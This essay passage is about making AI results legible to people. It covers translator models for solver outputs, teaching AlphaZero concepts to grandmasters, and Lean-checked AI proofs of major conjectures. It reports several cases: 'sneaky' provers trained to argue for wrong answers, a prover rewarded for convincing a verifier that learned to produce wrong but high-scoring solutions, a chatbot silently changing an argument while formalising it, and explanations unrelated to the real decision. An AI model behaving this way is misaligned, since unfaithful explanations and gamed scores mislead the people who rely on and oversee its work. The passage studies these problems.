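Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to write up the solution. Kim and Lee tried this on similar questions with much weaker models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then stopped changing it. A translator learned to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the final answer. A "sneaky" translator, which was given the right answer and had to avoid it, learned to argue for wrong ones.

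| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. But any translator that copies the final answer will be as accurate as the solver. Kim and Lee did not test the more important question of whether people find the translator's text easier to check. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured. The 22.3 percent figure may also make the ordinary method look worse than it is, because that prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee accept that this could be another main cause of the gap.

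This design has the advantage of leaving the solver's own reasoning ungraded. However, the translator only has to reach the same answer as the solver and can use a different argument to get there. That is fine in mathematics, where an argument's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer. It would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to know why a model had refused them a loan, because the translator might give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

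### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A translator can't help much if the answer depends on a concept that readers don't have. Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn such concepts, because Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became much stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach them to four grandmasters.

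AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explained the preference and that the network represented it as a direction *v* in its activations. They looked for a direction, with as few nonzero entries as possible, for which

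v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on a worse line)

at every move they compared. If AlphaZero's plan gained space and the alternatives didn't, for example, a direction that measured space would meet this condition. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve concepts it had learned late in training.

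Many of the directions they found were useless, such as those that applied to a single position. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters.

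The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on a few of these concepts, which nobody explained to them in words. Then they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster was scored on only 12 puzzles, except the fourth, who was scored on 16 and solved just one more after than before. The four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. That is a gain of 21 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so it probably wasn't just luck. But the new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. Also, an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and in the final test the grandmasters sometimes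 considered that move but played another.

In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a black pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance slightly weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen four moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterward. On another concept, which involved valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one, so the lesson didn't always work.

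These results are evidence that people can learn some of an expert system's unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero didn't have to play worse for the grandmasters to learn from it. But the researchers selected concepts that seemed teachable, and their students were some of the best players in the world, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could learn.

### Proofs that nobody has read

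In mathematics, some AI discoveries are easy to check. By July 2026, a counterexample that the AI model Fable helped to find had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, if a map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and a certain determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can reverse it. Someone can confirm a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output, so the map can't be reversed. Terence Tao noted that this counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

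The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was much harder to follow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that it came as 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note that doesn't contain the argument. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. He first said that a written version was over 250,000 pages long, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

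Checking the proof took about a day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein describes compiling all 175,187 files and running them through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. A second kernel, which other programmers wrote independently, also found no errors. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

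Fukui points out that journals have traditionally asked referees to do several jobs at once. Referees check that a proof is correct and that it proves what the author claims, judge whether the result is important, and consider whether other mathematicians can understand it. Their verdict also affects who gets credit. A proof assistant's kernel checks correctness completely and helps check that the proof matches the author's claim, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

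Small details can make a formal statement wrong. Lean gives the Riemann zeta function a value at one point where it normally has none, and an early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on that value. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Mathematicians noticed the problem, and the current version excludes that point. Alpöge's proof used Mathlib's statement, which experts had written and checked before the proof existed.

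Nor does a successful check show that a written version of the proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a chatbot to turn this mistaken argument into Lean:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, for x ≥ −1

The inequality is true, but the factors should be (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, so a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might trust the wrong argument.

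Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a major result that OpenAI released in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the written proof controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version needs five. They don't say that the written proof is wrong. It is 166 pages long, and Gamburd noted soon after the release that nobody had publicly said they had read all of it. Anyone who does will be following an argument that differs in places from the one the computer checked.

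### The understanding debt

Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis as an established fact, but very few could explain why it is true. Fukui calls this gap an "understanding debt". Until people understand the argument, they can't apply its methods to other problems.

The length of the Lean code is only part of the difficulty. In September, Claude also wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is more than 13 million lines long. Mathematicians have had a human proof since the 1990s, so they can understand why the theorem is true without reading the code. For the Riemann hypothesis, they have to reconstruct the explanation.

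That work began immediately, and within five days a team had shortened the proof to 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of its original length. No mathematician had read this version through either. Rubinstein used several AI models to help write a 265-page guide to the argument, but the guide doesn't prove 13 of the statements the argument relies on. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and traces the main difficulty to one estimate about sums over prime numbers. On 24 November, three mathematicians proposed an open online collaboration whose goals include a human-readable proof.

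OpenAI's other mathematical results have created similar work. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say in *oai-math-revised* that the company's write-ups can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations. They have invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve the write-ups.

People can also do this work before they publish. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge worked on all three and used AI heavily. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked highest. Alpöge and two colleagues had written it in a form people could read, as well as in Lean. The Riemann proof ranked lowest. The Riemann hypothesis may need a harder argument, but the Euler result shows that heavy use of AI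 doesn't have to leave mathematicians with a proof they can't read.

Even a short answer can leave people without an explanation. Anyone who checks the Jacobian counterexample will know that the conjecture is false, but they may not learn from the calculation why it fails or how they could have found the example. In August, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that AI's successes in mathematics had mostly been counterexamples. Gamburd quotes Gowers as wanting to see AI prove theorems with surprising methods that "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural", a quality that a proof-checking kernel can't test for.

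### How machine proofs differ from human ones

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs with Mathlib, a library written mostly by people. Mathematicians often shorten a proof by proving an intermediate claim once and using it several times. But 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent of Mathlib's.

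Aryal also measured how much each proof could be shortened by proving every repeated piece only once. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 percent of the possible reduction, and Mathlib's achieved 73 percent. For example, if a proof takes 1,000 steps with no reuse and 400 with full reuse, it would take 814 steps at OpenAI's rate and 562 at Mathlib's.

OpenAI's proofs more often use automatic tools that fill in routine steps, which seems to explain some of this gap. But most of the gap remained among proofs that didn't use these tools, where the figures were 55 and 86 percent. Aryal also found that the tools were the main reason OpenAI's proofs were longer. The remaining gap may partly reflect editing, because contributors to Mathlib, a shared library, want to reuse one another's work. Avoiding repetition also doesn't guarantee clarity, since a very short proof can be extremely hard to follow.

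### Paying for explanations

In all of these cases, a computer could supply the reward by comparing an answer with a key, recording who won a game, or running a proof through a kernel. The rewards didn't depend on whether a person could follow the result. Where people came to understand more, someone had done extra work, such as designing puzzles for grandmasters or writing a guide to a proof.

This extra work doesn't have to make the original system worse. Kirchner and colleagues gave up accuracy because they used the same text as both the model's working and an explanation for readers. A company that explains its results afterwards can keep the accuracy but has to pay for the explanation. It may decide not to pay, since a correct proof gets press coverage whether or not people can follow it. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Tao proposes a project that uses AI to increase human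 understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it.

Developers could also reward signs of readability directly, such as a small verifier's score or the amount of repetition in a proof. This is risky when the same score is also used to judge whether an answer is correct. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. In the early rounds it learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, until fewer than 20 percent of its answers were correct. Lean makes this safer because its kernel rejects invalid proofs, however tidy they look. A model could still exploit the measure of readability, but the worst result would be a correct proof that people found hard to read.

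Most important decisions have no equivalent of a kernel. Fukui notes that no machine can decide whether a doctor's judgement was wise, because that depends on evidence about the world as well as on logic. If an AI system recommends an unusual treatment and doctors can't follow its reasons, they may not know whether it was right until they see what happens to patients.
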